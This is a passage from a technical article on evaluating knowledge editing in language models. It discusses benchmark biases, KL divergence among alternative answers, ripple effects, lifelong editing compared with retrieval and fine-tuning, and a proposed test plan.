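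Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the new statement was true. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but called the statement true only 37.3% of the time. The correct reply was always "true", so a model that tends to answer "false" would score badly whatever it had learned. Another method, EMMET, showed the opposite pattern on MQuAKE, scoring 38.2% on the direct question and 74.1% on the true-or-false one. Adding an equal number of false statements would separate knowledge from a tendency to give one answer.

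The central criticism of the benchmarks still holds. A test that checks only for the new answer can't distinguish a learned fact from an association between two names.

### Changes that the edited answer hides

Two edits can give the new answer the same probability but affect the alternatives differently. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" at 60%, "France" at 30% and "Rome" at 10%. Two edits both raise "Rome" to 85%:

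| Version | Rome | Paris | France | Divergence among the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 10% | 60% | 30% | – |
| First edit | 85% | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| Second edit | 85% | 1% | 14% | 1.19 nats |

The last column shows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the probabilities before and after the edit. It is calculated without "Rome", with the other probabilities rescaled to add up to 100%. Both edits have the same efficacy, but only the first keeps "Paris" twice as likely as "France".

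Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, found that such hidden changes can be large. They made 3,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B by fine-tuning one matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.77% efficacy, but the divergence among the other answers was 8.97 nats and specificity was 1.87%. Their method stops raising the new answer's probability at 85% and penalizes changes among the other answers and at earlier positions in the prompt. Its efficacy was similar (99.70%), but the divergence was 0.15 nats and specificity was 44.75%. Without the penalty on the other answers, specificity fell to 9.15%, so that penalty accounts for much of the gain.

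The protection lowered generalization to 47.4%, compared with 55.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Raising the 85% limit to nearly 100% increased generalization to 62.4% but lowered specificity to 19.5%. Keeping everything else fixed may also conflict with ripple effects, which require some other answers to change.

### What ought to change

Hase and colleagues object that it is often unclear what an edited model should believe. If Lind now leads Norvik, Berg may or may not still sit on the board. If an edit makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else. The right conclusion depends on what the model already believes and on how reliable the new information is, but an edit request usually comes without a source or context.

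To get a clear standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where a person was educated affects their likely occupation. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on sentences about this world, edited it, and compared the results with the probabilities that a Bayesian model calculated from the same evidence. The model gave the edited facts correctly 100% of the time. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. The experiment used one small model and one fine-tuning method, so the 1% figure may not apply to larger models.

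Many practical uses of editing need only a limited set of consequences to be correct. A company that updates its customer assistant can list the questions whose answers must change, such as who leads Norvik, and those whose answers must not, such as where it is based. It can leave out Berg's seat on the board until it has that information. Cohen and colleagues similarly test only facts within two steps of the edit. Hase and colleagues note that a rational agent should not spend all its effort on keeping its beliefs consistent. Their objection still matters for claims that a method updates a model's beliefs in general.

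### Editing, retrieval and fine-tuning on a stream of facts

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared the alternatives on real changes to the Wikidata database. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, contains 506,035 questions about facts that people added or changed between February and July 2024. They tested five models with 7–8 billion parameters.

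- **Weight editing:** ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer but fell back to the accuracy of the unedited model within 10,000.
- **Light fine-tuning:** LoRA worked well for about 100,000 updates, then declined. Averaging the new LoRA weights with the earlier ones after each batch made it slower to learn at first but more stable, and it did best of the methods that add no time to each answer.
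- **Retrieval:** Looking up stored questions and answers gave nearly perfect results on the original questions and 78.6% on paraphrases. It at most doubled the time per answer.

Retrieval hardly helped with multi-step questions. Suppose the database contains the facts that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The question "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?" doesn't mention "iPod", so a search can easily miss the second fact. The system found both facts for only 10% of such questions, and even then the models often failed to combine them.

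Later results, including those of Ren and colleagues, also favour retrieval. The evidence for fine-tuning is more mixed. After 1,000 separate edits, a model edited with Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning method answered 40.5% of the edited questions correctly, compared with an average of about 3% for the other methods, but it preserved at most 20.4% of unrelated answers. Jeong and colleagues made up to 150,000 zsRE edits while keeping efficacy near 90% and specificity near 60%. However, they trained on all the facts together in shuffled order, which isn't possible when facts arrive over time, and their main scores use teacher forcing.

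### A test plan

The tests below need two baselines from the unedited model. The first is its answers to every question, saved before editing. The second is its answers to the same questions with the new facts in its prompt. An edit that does worse than the second baseline needs some other advantage, such as speed.

1. **The edited fact.** Ask for it directly, then in a negated sentence and as a true-or-false question, with equal numbers of true and false statements. Use only negated prompts that the unedited model handles correctly.

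2. **Paraphrases.** Include questions with task instructions and questions in the style of real users, as well as reworded sentences.

3. **Consequences.** For each type of fact, list what must change, what must stay the same and what is undefined, and score only the first two. For two-step questions, test each step separately as well. If the model gets the first step right 90% of the time and the second 80%, about 72% is a reasonable expectation for both together. A much lower score means that the model fails to combine them.

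4. **Neighbours.** Ask for other facts about the same subject and for the same kind of fact about similar subjects. On a sample of these prompts, also measure the KL divergence from the unedited model, which can reveal a shift before the top answer changes.

5. **Free generation.** Let the model write and stop by itself in all the tests above, and judge the whole answer. Have people check a sample of the judgements. For a reasoning model, read some of the reasoning for returns to the old fact.

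6. **General ability.** Run the tests and apply the rollback limits already described for accumulating edits.
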